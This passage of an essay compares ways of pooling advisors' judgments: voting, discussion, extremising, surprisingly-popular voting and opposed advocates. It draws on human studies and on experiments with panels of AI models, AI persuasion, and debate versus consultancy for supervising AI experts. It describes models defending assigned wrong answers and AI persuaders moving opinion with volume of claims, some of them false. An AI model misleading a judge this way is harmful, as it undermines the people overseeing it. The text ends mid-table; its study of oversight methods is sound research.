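Weighted by how often each row occurs, the last column averages exactly 60 percent, so individual accuracy has not changed. But all five advisors have read the same answers, which puts them all in the same row and makes their errors slightly correlated. As a result, a majority of the five is right 67.5 percent of the time after one round, down from 68.3 percent before they read anything.

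The result depends on advisors counting their peers' answers without weighing the reasons for them. In the bridge example, "17 percent" would count as one answer among five, whether the advisor who gave it had a diver's report or a hunch. Suppose instead that an advisor can recognise good reasoning, so that a right answer adds two counters and a wrong one adds only one. Discussion would then improve his judgment, with three right answers and two wrong ones raising his chance of being right from 60 to 66.7 percent.

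One experiment in *Debate or Vote* shows how much advisors might gain if they could recognize correct answers. The researchers let any copy of Qwen that reached the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. On formal logic, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 68.3 percent after five rounds, compared with 54.0 percent from voting. This rule can't be used in practice because it requires already knowing the answer.

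Real models do respond to reasons. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, about 69 percent of the influence of a peer's message on one of the models came from its reasoning, and the rest from the bare answer. The counters are therefore too simple to describe them. But discussion will still bring a model no gain on average unless it finds correct reasoning more persuasive than incorrect reasoning.

Differences in the advisors' ability may also matter. When Yang and colleagues paired a weak judge with a much stronger one for up to three rounds of rebuttal, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision. Pairs from the same model family, or of two top models, gained at most 5 points. The large gains may come partly from how the program handled unreadable first replies. It recorded them as votes for option A and didn't log how often this happened.

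### More agreement, including on wrong answers

*Who Convinced Whom?* separates the effect of peer discussion from the effect of thinking again. Three copies of a model either debated for three rounds or reconsidered alone for three rounds, a condition the researchers call reflection. For two of the three models tested, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. For the third, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

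Debate also made the copies more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Compared with reflection, the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer rose by 3.1, 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points for the three models. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time.

The researchers extended some debates to twelve rounds and looked at the questions on which the copies had initially disagreed. By the end, 94 to 99 percent of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent after reflection. These groups, mentioned earlier, were equivalent to barely more than one independent voter after debate and about two after reflection. By the formula, their errors correlated at about 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. Because the copies initially disagreed on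 these questions, their errors may be less independent on ordinary questions, even without debate.

All three models were small, with 8 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and each debated only with copies of itself. These figures may not apply to every panel. Larger models might be better at telling good arguments from bad, and in Schneider and Schramm's forecasting experiment, different models gained slightly from exchange while copies of the same model didn't.

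However, a different panel came to agree just as quickly. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct. The models were unanimous on 39.5 percent of the programs before any exchange, and on 95.2 percent after one round of reading each other's verdicts and short excerpts of reasoning. Accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent.

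The errors became much harder to spot after discussion. In the first vote the panel was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds of discussion it was wrong about 22, all by unanimous vote. A director who investigates split votes would have looked into two thirds of the mistakes before the discussion and none afterwards.

Shu also tested what caused the agreement. Asking each judge to take a second careful look, with no information about the others, produced 79.6 percent of the increase in unanimity. Showing the others' verdicts without their reasons produced 91.5 percent. Excerpts of the reasoning added only a little more, so most of the agreement did not come from argument.

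The two experiments measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning accounted for most of a message's influence. *Who Convinced Whom?* measured how far a message moved one model towards a disagreeing peer's answer. Shu measured how often seven judges ended up agreeing, which many of them would have done without any message. Shu's excerpts were also limited to 400 characters, perhaps too few for a good argument. More than half of the original 600 programs dropped out because some judge gave an unreadable reply, usually on a program the panel disagreed about, so the results describe the easier cases.

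Asking advisors why they changed their minds may reveal less than the director hopes. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, researchers made models answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. When a model was going to change its answer, this early answer already matched the new one 49 to 65 percent of the time, so the reasons it wrote often came after the decision. With human advisors, the director can at least check whether the reasons refer to something new, such as the diver's report.

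### When people see each other's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known evidence that influence harms human crowds. Its 144 participants estimated quantities more than once, and some learned the others' estimates, or their average, between attempts. The estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. Participants also became more confident without good reason.

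Lorenz and colleagues also warn that convergence can mislead someone who consults the group from outside, because the truth can end up near the edge of the range of estimates or beyond it. Suppose the true risk for the bridge is 8 percent. The five original estimates ran from 1 to 17 percent and averaged 5. If the advisors see one another's numbers and change theirs to 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the average is still 5, but the director now thinks 8 percent is out of the question, even though one advisor originally estimated 17.

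This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Buenos Aires experiment, in which discussion greatly improved a crowd's estimates. Participants in the first experiment saw only numbers, while those in Buenos Aires could explain how they had reached theirs and correct one another's reasoning. In both experiments, people who influenced each other became more alike, although the separate groups in Buenos Aires still differed from one another.

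Sharing numerical estimates without discussion doesn't always do harm. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the earlier findings with a mathematical model and concluded that whether influence helps or hurts depends on how accurate and how varied the crowd's estimates are at the start.

The bridge estimates show why. Suppose each advisor moves halfway from his own figure to the group's average of 5 percent. The estimates of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 17 become 3, 3.5, 3.5, 4 and 11. Their average is still 5, but their median has risen from 2 to 3.5. The same shift makes the median more accurate if the true risk is 5 percent and less accurate if it is 2 percent.

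The average itself changes if some people give way more than others. If the man who wrote 17 percent holds firm and the other four move halfway, the average rises to 6.2 percent. If only he moves halfway, it falls to 3.8 percent. Influence improves an average when the people who hold firm are nearer the truth. They may hold firm because they know more, but also because they are stubborn or have an interest in the result.

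### Advocates aren't meant to be independent

In a judged debate, the director assigns the advocates opposite answers, so whenever one is right the other is wrong. If she counted them as voters they would always tie, and their effective number has no useful meaning. The experiments by Choi and colleagues and in *Who Convinced Whom?* had no judge or assigned sides, and any participant could adopt a peer's answer. Their results are evidence against treating agreement after discussion as several independent opinions. The experiments did not test whether a judge decides better after hearing two advocates who never agree.

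Common causes still matter in a judged debate, particularly when several judges vote on the outcome, as Irving and colleagues suggested. Judges who don't confer can't copy one another, but the debate they all heard is what Dietrich and Spiekermann would call a common cause of their opinions.

Suppose 85 percent of debates point to the right answer, and each judge who hears one is right 80 percent of the time. The other 15 percent are misleading, perhaps because one advocate has hidden a flaw that his opponent missed, and each judge is then right only 20 percent of the time. Overall, one judge is right 71 percent of the time. A majority of nine is right 84 percent of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 85 percent.

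The director could raise that limit by holding three separate debates, each with its own advocates and judge, and taking the majority verdict. If one opponent misses a flaw, the other two might catch it. But that wouldn't help if all six advocates relied on the same slanted summary.

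## Which method brings out what was left out?

Suppose the director must choose a contractor to strengthen the bridge, and three advisors have looked into two firms, A and B. All three know the same four points in A's favour. Each also knows two points in B's favour that the other two don't. Every point carries the same weight.

| | Points for A | Points for B | Better firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna knows | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6 | A |
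| Ben knows | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 8 | A |
| Carol knows | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, 10 | A |
| All three together know | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | B |

This is a hidden profile. In a sealed vote, the advisors choose A by three to zero, although the points they know between them favor B by six to four. None of them has reasoned badly or withheld anything. A fourth advisor of the same kind, with two new points for B, would make the vote four to zero for A while B's lead on the points grew to eight to four.

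The advisors can discover this only by sharing the facts themselves. According to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, a group's only chance seems to be exchanging all the raw arguments for and against each option. In this example, if each advisor mentions only one of his or her two points for B, all three will know four points for each firm and have no reason to prefer either.

### Why a meeting often misses the better option

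Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave two reasons why facts might not come out in a meeting. The first is that more people can mention a fact that everyone knows. Suppose each advisor has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. Each point for A is known to all three advisors, so the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Each point for B is known to only one, so its chance is 30 percent. On average the advisors mention 2.6 points for A and 1.8 for B, which makes A sound like the better firm. The second reason is that people tend to remember and mention facts that support what they already prefer, partly because others expect them to argue for it.

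Stasser and Titus tested this with students in groups of four, in an election experiment that Sunstein later used to argue against discussion. The best candidate had eight attractive traits, and each of his two rivals had four. In some groups, every member read about all the traits, and 83 percent of those groups chose the best candidate. In the others, each member read about all four of the best candidate's unattractive traits but only two of his eight attractive ones. The members of each group still had the complete list between them, but only 18 percent of these groups chose him.

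The members of the successful groups each had all the information before the discussion, so their success is little evidence that discussion can bring out hidden information. Sunstein mistakenly described them as having about two thirds of the information.

The groups' decisions in this experiment mostly followed the preferences members had before discussion. In 31 groups, at least three of the four members initially preferred the same candidate, and 30 of those groups chose him. Only seven of the groups whose facts were divided among the members chose the best candidate, and in each of those seven, at least two members had preferred him at the start. After talking, members of the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's merits than before, but no more of his faults, although their colleagues knew of faults they hadn't read about. Everyone had been warned in the instructions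 that other members might have different information.

Later experiments found much the same. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had them all. Larger groups don't solve the problem, because they typically talk for longer but spend a larger share of that time on what everyone already knows.

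What a group discusses matters more than how long it talks. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all members already knew, but only the amount of discussion about facts that a single member had known beforehand affected how well they chose.

People may still choose wrongly after hearing the missing facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that most people who started with misleading information failed to identify the right option, because they judged facts by how well they fitted what they already preferred. This bias was in each person's own judgment, so better rules for meetings wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Anna may hear all six points for B and decide that the four she didn't know about are minor.

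The director could therefore ask for facts as well as verdicts in the envelopes. Three complete lists would give her all ten points without anyone having to speak, and she has no preference of her own to defend yet. But the advisors may list mainly the facts that support their choice, as they do aloud.

### Disagreement before the meeting

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more facts if they began by disagreeing. In some groups, they arranged the information so that two members would lean towards one inferior candidate and two towards the other. These groups did no better than groups whose information all pointed to the same inferior candidate. They chose the best candidate 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the other groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

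Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, thought this was a poor test because earlier researchers had controlled only what people read, which didn't always determine what they preferred. So Schulz-Hardt's team asked people which option they preferred and used the answers to form the groups.

Their participants, in groups of three, chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each participant read only three of C's good points and all three bad ones, and read all four of each rival's good points but only two of the bad ones. Most therefore preferred a rival, though a few already preferred C.

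| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose C | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same inferior candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| They disagree, but nobody prefers C | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| They disagree, and one prefers C | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| Everyone has read everything | 19 of 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. The difference between 7 and 26 percent is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the discussion records support it. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71 percent of the available facts and talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 54 percent and 15 minutes for groups that agreed. In one of the groups that agreed, the members found that they all preferred the same candidate and chose him without mentioning any facts.

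Groups with three different opinions did no better than groups with two. Groups in which everyone disagreed chose C 43 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for groups with a single dissenter.

These results also allow a comparison with pooling, which Sunstein's examples did not. In every group with divided facts, at most one of the three members preferred C, the right answer, before the discussion, so C could at best have reached a three-way tie in a sealed vote. Discussion led 40 of the 116 groups, about a third, to choose C.

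That share may be higher than a director could expect in practice. The participants knew that one candidate was clearly the best, that the group had enough information to identify him, and that a right answer would enter them in a prize draw. They had no other interest in which candidate was chosen. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, because the groups depended on what people already preferred.

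Sealed envelopes are still useful before such a discussion because they show who disagrees. If the director has ten advisors and plans two meetings of five, she can put a dissenter in each meeting. If all ten agree, this experiment suggests that a meeting by itself is unlikely to reveal much, and she would do better to ask each advisor what facts they relied on.

### What an average loses, and what a correction can recover

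Even if the advisors never meet, a better formula can recover some of the information that a simple vote or average discards. Suppose three people are judging whether a suspect is guilty, starting from even odds. Each has found a separate clue that doubles the odds of guilt. Each therefore puts the odds at 2 to 1, or a 67 percent chance of guilt, and their average is also 67 percent.

But their combined evidence is stronger than that. Independent clues multiply the odds, so the three together give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent. The average can't reach this figure because it never goes above the highest individual answer.

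*Extremising* corrects an average by moving it further from 50 percent. One common formula replaces a probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where a is larger than 1. If p is two thirds and a is 3, the result is 89 percent. The director would have to choose a, however, and the right value depends on what lies behind the numbers. In the table, each clue doubles the odds in one direction or the other.

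| Clues behind three answers of 67% | What all the clues support |
|---|---|
| Each person has a different clue pointing to guilt | 89% |
| All three have the same clue pointing to guilt | 67% |
| All three have the same two clues pointing to guilt, and each also has a different clue pointing to innocence | 33% |

The bottom row is a hidden profile, based on an example in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*. Each of three people sees the same two clues for guilt and a different clue for innocence, so all three lean towards guilt. Together, they have two clues for guilt and three for innocence. A rule that gives confident voters more weight and treats them as independent still gives a guilty verdict. Extremising makes this worse by raising the probability of guilt from 67 percent to 89 percent, when the combined evidence supports 33 percent.

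Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a correction that uses an extra question to find out how much of the advisors' information is shared. Each advisor gives an estimate and then predicts the average of the others' estimates. Suppose five engineers estimate the cost of strengthening the bridge. All have read a report that suggests £4 million, and each gives the report and his own inspection equal weight.

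| £ million | Eng. 1 | Eng. 2 | Eng. 3 | Eng. 4 | Eng. 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own inspection suggests | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| His estimate | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |
| His prediction for the others | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 5 |

To make his prediction, each engineer reasons that the others have also read the report. He doesn't know what their inspections showed, so he guesses that they agree with his estimate and predicts a figure halfway between that estimate and £4 million.

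The average estimate is £6 million and the average prediction is £5 million. The predictions are closer to the shared report, so the gap suggests that the private information supports a higher figure. The simplest version of the correction adds the £1 million gap to the average estimate, giving £7 million. Weighting the report and the five inspections equally would have given £7.33 million. The original average was too low because it gave the report half the weight instead of a sixth.

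This correction can also detect a hidden profile. In the case of the suspect, each person knows that the others have seen the two incriminating clues but doesn't know that their remaining clues point to innocence. If all three reason correctly from the odds, each predicts that the others will average 79 percent. They actually average 67, so the correction lowers the figure to about 54 percent, which is closer to 33 but still well above it. The correction works only if people can tell which of their facts are common knowledge, and Anna, Ben and Carol might not be able to.

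The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec and colleagues devised, does something similar for votes. Advisors vote and predict how the vote will go, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than they predicted. Suppose seven of ten advisors say a bridge is safe and three say it isn't. The seven have read only the inspection summary and expect 90 percent of the votes to be for "safe". The three have seen the diver's report, know that few others have, and expect 70 percent. On average, the advisors predict 84 percent for "safe" and 16 percent for "unsafe". "Unsafe" gets 30 percent, so the rule picks it even though most advisors voted "safe".

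The rule works in this case because only people who know an unusual fact can foresee that they will lose the vote. But the rule needs at least one voter who has reached the right answer. If Anna, Ben and Carol all vote for A, B gets no votes, so it can't be more popular than predicted.

The director can't learn what the missing fact was from any of these formulas. She may learn that the cost is probably nearer £7 million than £6 million, but not that the inspections found corroded steel, so she can't check the finding or ask a contractor about it. But a large gap between answers and predictions suggests that somebody knows something the others don't, and she can then ask the advisors in the minority what they have seen.

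### Sending people to look

If no advisor knows a fact, someone has to look for it. Dewatripont and Tirole expected two opposed advocates to do this better than one neutral investigator, but a fair test would compare them with two neutral investigators.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, ran a test of this kind with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. One man had knocked down his friend, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the question was whether the stabbing was self-defence. Students could buy facts from the experimenter on five occasions, at a price that rose with every fact they bought. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

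Half the students were partisans, who would earn more if their client won. The other half were neutral, with instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Lind and colleagues also controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts that a student found would favour the student's own side. (For a pair of neutral students, they simply picked one party and counted the facts that favoured it.)

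| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by a partisan facing a partisan | Facts bought by a neutral student working with another |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisans searched significantly more than neutral students when the facts were against them, but not when the evidence was balanced or favourable. Lind and colleagues suggest that a partisan who is ahead has little use for more facts, while one who is behind has to keep buying them to find enough that help. Neutral students stop when they feel sure what happened.

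Two partisans with uneven evidence bought 44.5 facts between them, and two neutral students bought 42.5, so competition changed who did the searching much more than it changed the total. It didn't give the judge more facts either. The pairs of partisans presented 18 or 19 different facts on average and the neutral pairs about 20, which is not a reliable difference.

It did change what the judge heard. When a quarter of the facts favoured one side, neutral pairs presented them in about that proportion, 25 to 75. Partisan pairs presented them as 36 to 64, which made the contest look closer, because the weaker side searched harder. As the table shows, the partisan who was behind bought 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, about 7, helped him. His opponent bought 17, of which three quarters, about 13, helped her. If each passed on only the helpful ones, the weaker side would supply about 35 percent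 of what the judge heard.

This is a fault only if the first facts found were typical of all the evidence. If three quarters of all the evidence about the bridge favours keeping it open, two advocates will make the question look more evenly balanced than it is. But if the early evidence leans that way by chance, the losing side's extra effort helps to correct the imbalance, whereas neutral investigators will report it as they found it. The director can partly protect herself by asking how long each advocate searched and how much of what they found did not help their case.

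Appointing an advocate for only one side was worse. When a partisan worked opposite a neutral student, evenly split evidence reached the judge as 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour, and evidence that favoured him 75 to 25 reached the judge as 88 to 12. The neutral student presented facts for both sides, so nobody made up for what the partisan had left out.

The experiment tested only part of the advocacy theory. Students could decide how many facts to buy but not where to look, so an advocate for closure had no equivalent of going straight to the archive that might hold the old drawings. The experimenter also held a stock of relevant facts, and the students knew they would get something for their points, whereas a real advisor may search for a week and find nothing. But the theory also assumes that neutral investigators won't work hard unless their pay depends on it. The neutral students believed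 they would earn more by saving their points and had nothing to gain from the verdict, yet they bought about as many facts as the partisans. Each figure in the table is based on only eight to ten students, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Even two tireless advocates have no reason to raise a point that helps neither of them.

### Appointed and sincere opponents

Many organisations that want opposition appoint a devil's advocate. In a related technique, *dialectical inquiry*, the group also hears a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, citing a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk among others, say such techniques improve group decisions. But they point out that the techniques also structure the discussion, so the improvement may not come from the dissent.

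In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to finish them.

*Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, also studied assigned advocates, but measured what group members said. It compared an advocacy procedure with free discussion in groups whose members held different facts. The groups that used advocacy discussed more of the facts that everyone knew and more of those that only one member knew. That should help the director, but it doesn't guarantee that the balance between the two kinds changes. If Anna, Ben and Carol mentioned four points for each firm instead of two, B's advantage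 would still be hidden.

Does an appointed opponent make other people think as hard as a sincere one does? Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment designed to separate sincerity from the quality of the arguments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read views that she believed came from other people, but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with her that the compensation should be low. A third either also agreed or argued for a high award.

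Some participants believed that this dissenter meant what he said, while others knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were word for word the same for both groups. Afterwards, each participant listed her thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were her own and how many repeated what she had read.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison with sincere dissent, a devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for the view they already held. The 2001 experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. It also varied whether the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the side he had to argue, knew that he disagreed with it, or didn't know his opinion. A sincere dissenter was more effective than the devil's advocate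 in all three cases.

Even when the devil's advocate believed his own case and the group knew it, he had less effect than a dissenter nobody had appointed. Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who led this research, suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is partly because people can't properly argue with someone who is playing a part. She also says that a sincere challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even when the challenger is wrong. The airline experiment supports that second point, since groups that disagreed did better even if none of their members preferred the right pilot.

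These experiments measured the thoughts and ideas of people who heard the dissent, but didn't test whether an opponent would find and produce a document. If an appointed advocate presents the diver's report, the director learns about the riverbed even if the advocate doesn't believe his own argument. So sincerity probably matters most when the group already has the facts and needs to look at them differently, and least when someone has to find missing facts in an archive.

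The director may be able to have both. At the start she asked the man who wrote 17 percent to argue for closing the bridge, so her advocate already believed the case. Sealed estimates let her find such a person before she assigns sides. If all five advisors had written 2 percent, she would have had to appoint someone to argue a case he didn't believe, or look for a sixth advisor.

### Outvoted AI models that were right

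In panels of AI models, a dissenting model may have the right answer and lose the vote. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens after a debate among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, three models from different companies. Each model answered 1,754 test questions alone. Over two rounds, it then read the others' answers and could revise its own, stating each time whether it had changed its answer and why. A majority vote decided the group's answer.

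The models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of them, or about one in four. The majority vote was right on 74.3 percent of all the questions. Siding with the minority only when it was right would have raised that to 84.3 percent. On the remaining 15.7 percent, neither side had the right answer, so no rule for choosing between them would have helped.

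The minority was wrong three times out of four, so always siding with it would have greatly reduced accuracy. He and colleagues therefore gave the complete record of each debate to another model, GPT-4o, and asked it to rule. It correctly overturned the majority 70 times and wrongly overturned it 94 times, which left accuracy 1.37 percentage points lower than it would have been without a judge.

He and colleagues think the judge failed because it shared the debaters' blind spots. That is plausible, since different models often make the same mistakes, but their figures suggest that the judge did get useful information from the debates. When it sided with a minority, that minority was right 43 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent for minorities in general. That was still too low, because overturning a vote helps only if the minority is right more than half the time. The judge might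 have done some good if it had overturned only the votes it was most confident were wrong.

Their own solution was a small statistical program that uses 22 measurements of a debate, including how much the other models supported each side's reasoning, whether the minority held its position throughout and whether it introduced new arguments. The program overturned the majority only 48 times and was right in 39 of those cases. Accuracy rose by 1.71 points.

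That gain is probably somewhat too high. He and colleagues chose a separate confidence threshold for the program on each of the six tests, picking the one that worked best on the same questions they used to report the results. With a single threshold for all the tests, also chosen afterwards, the gain was 1.08 points. The program also relied partly on AI judgment, because eight of its measurements were GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. Without them, the gain was still 1.43 points, down from 1.71.

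The study can't show whether the right answers came from facts that the other models lacked. Some were probably lucky guesses. It also counted votes only after the debate, so it missed any model that began with the right answer and gave it up. The judge, GPT-4o, was an old model by 2026, and a stronger one might evaluate the arguments better.

The program did best on grade-school maths problems, where a model can show exactly where the others went wrong. It recovered 11 of the 16 correct minority answers and made no wrong reversals. On common-sense questions, where several answers can sound reasonable, the minority was right almost half the time, but the program recovered only 3 correct answers out of 54 and made 2 wrong reversals.

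## Does an opponent protect a judge from a persuasive advisor?

The director may have every relevant fact and still choose wrongly because one advisor argues much better than the others. The usual remedy is to give that advisor an opponent. How much she needs one depends on how much a skilled persuader can sway her when nobody answers him.

### What a persuader can do unopposed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, and participants weren't told which. Other participants chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic as a baseline.

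The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which AI beat them |
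|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

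The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

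A large 2025 study had a similar result, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). It found that how much factual information a message contained mattered more than tailoring it to the listener or using a bigger model. The haulier's friend may therefore be able to persuade the director without knowing anything about her, as long as he has plenty to tell her about the bridge.

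Most of the effect wears off, but that does little to help a director who signs the order the same afternoon. Five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by people from 7.3 to 0.4.

The policy questions had no right answers, so these experiments measured how far people's views moved, not how often a persuader led them to a wrong answer. No one argued against the persuader either.

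### Testing the opponent

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers need questions with known answers that the judge can't answer alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but never the story. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short passages, which the software confirmed were genuine.

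In the consultancy version, one expert argued for a randomly chosen answer, so trusting the expert was no better than guessing. The expert had twice as much space per turn as each debater, so the judge received as much argument as in a debate.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy after debate | Judge's accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, mostly student debaters | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

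The ten-point difference with human experts was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the two-point difference with GPT-4 could have been chance. GPT-4 was a poor debater by human standards, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated passages it had already shown. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87 percent of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent if it defended the right one.

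Judges were right 60 percent of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74 percent with a consultant implies that they were right about 88 percent of the time when he was honest. With an opponent present, they were right 84 percent of the time. The opponent therefore raises accuracy by about 24 points when the advisor is misleading and lowers it by about 4 when he is honest. For a director, these effects would cancel out if her advisor were honest about six times in seven. That is only a rough guide, because these judges knew that the consultant had an even chance of being wrong, and a judge who expected honesty would probably be easier to fool.

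Michael and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes, about 25 in consultancies and 25 in debates. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 percent of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 33 percent of the mistaken debates, including some of the same ones, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply to the argument that had persuaded her. A director can avoid that last error by always allowing one more round.

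The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy some months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. The result needed repeating, preferably with AI debaters that could argue properly.

### Better AI debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* repeated the comparison in 2024. Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question and again let debaters show verified quotations. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after consultancy, and 60 percent with no expert to help them. AI judges scored 76, 54 and 48 percent.

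Khan and colleagues then made the experts more persuasive. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not read the story either, picked the one most likely to win the judge over. Judges made more mistakes as consultants became more persuasive, but fewer as debaters did, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In each of those debates, however, both sides were copies of the same model, so the opponent became more persuasive at the same rate as the persuader.

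The verified quotations also mattered. Khan and colleagues expected that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems. Debate had also helped less in the story experiments when the judge could read the passage. The opponent's value in those experiments therefore probably came more from supplying evidence the judge lacked than from helping her weigh the evidence she had.

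Elasky and colleagues objected that the consultancy test makes an unfair comparison, because a consultant forced to defend an answer he thinks is wrong may argue badly. In their own study, described earlier, a model defended a solution it had produced, and the critic was free to agree with it. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, rose by 14 to 16 points under the main instructions. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

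A single critique accounted for nearly all of this, and later rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. That seems to conflict with the advice to allow one more round, but the tasks differ. Once a critic names an input that breaks a program, the judge can check it herself. A reply can add more in a dispute about a character's motives or how stone behaves in a flood.

### Judges who already have an opinion

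The judges in the story experiments began with no view because they hadn't read the stories, but the director has probably had an opinion about the bridge for years. To study judges who already had views, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that people often misunderstand and wrote ten pairs of statements about each.

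One pair concerned supersonic airliners. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and then concluded they weren't viable. Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judge chose again. In consultancy, only one copy argued for a statement, and the judge questioned that copy.

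| Human judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
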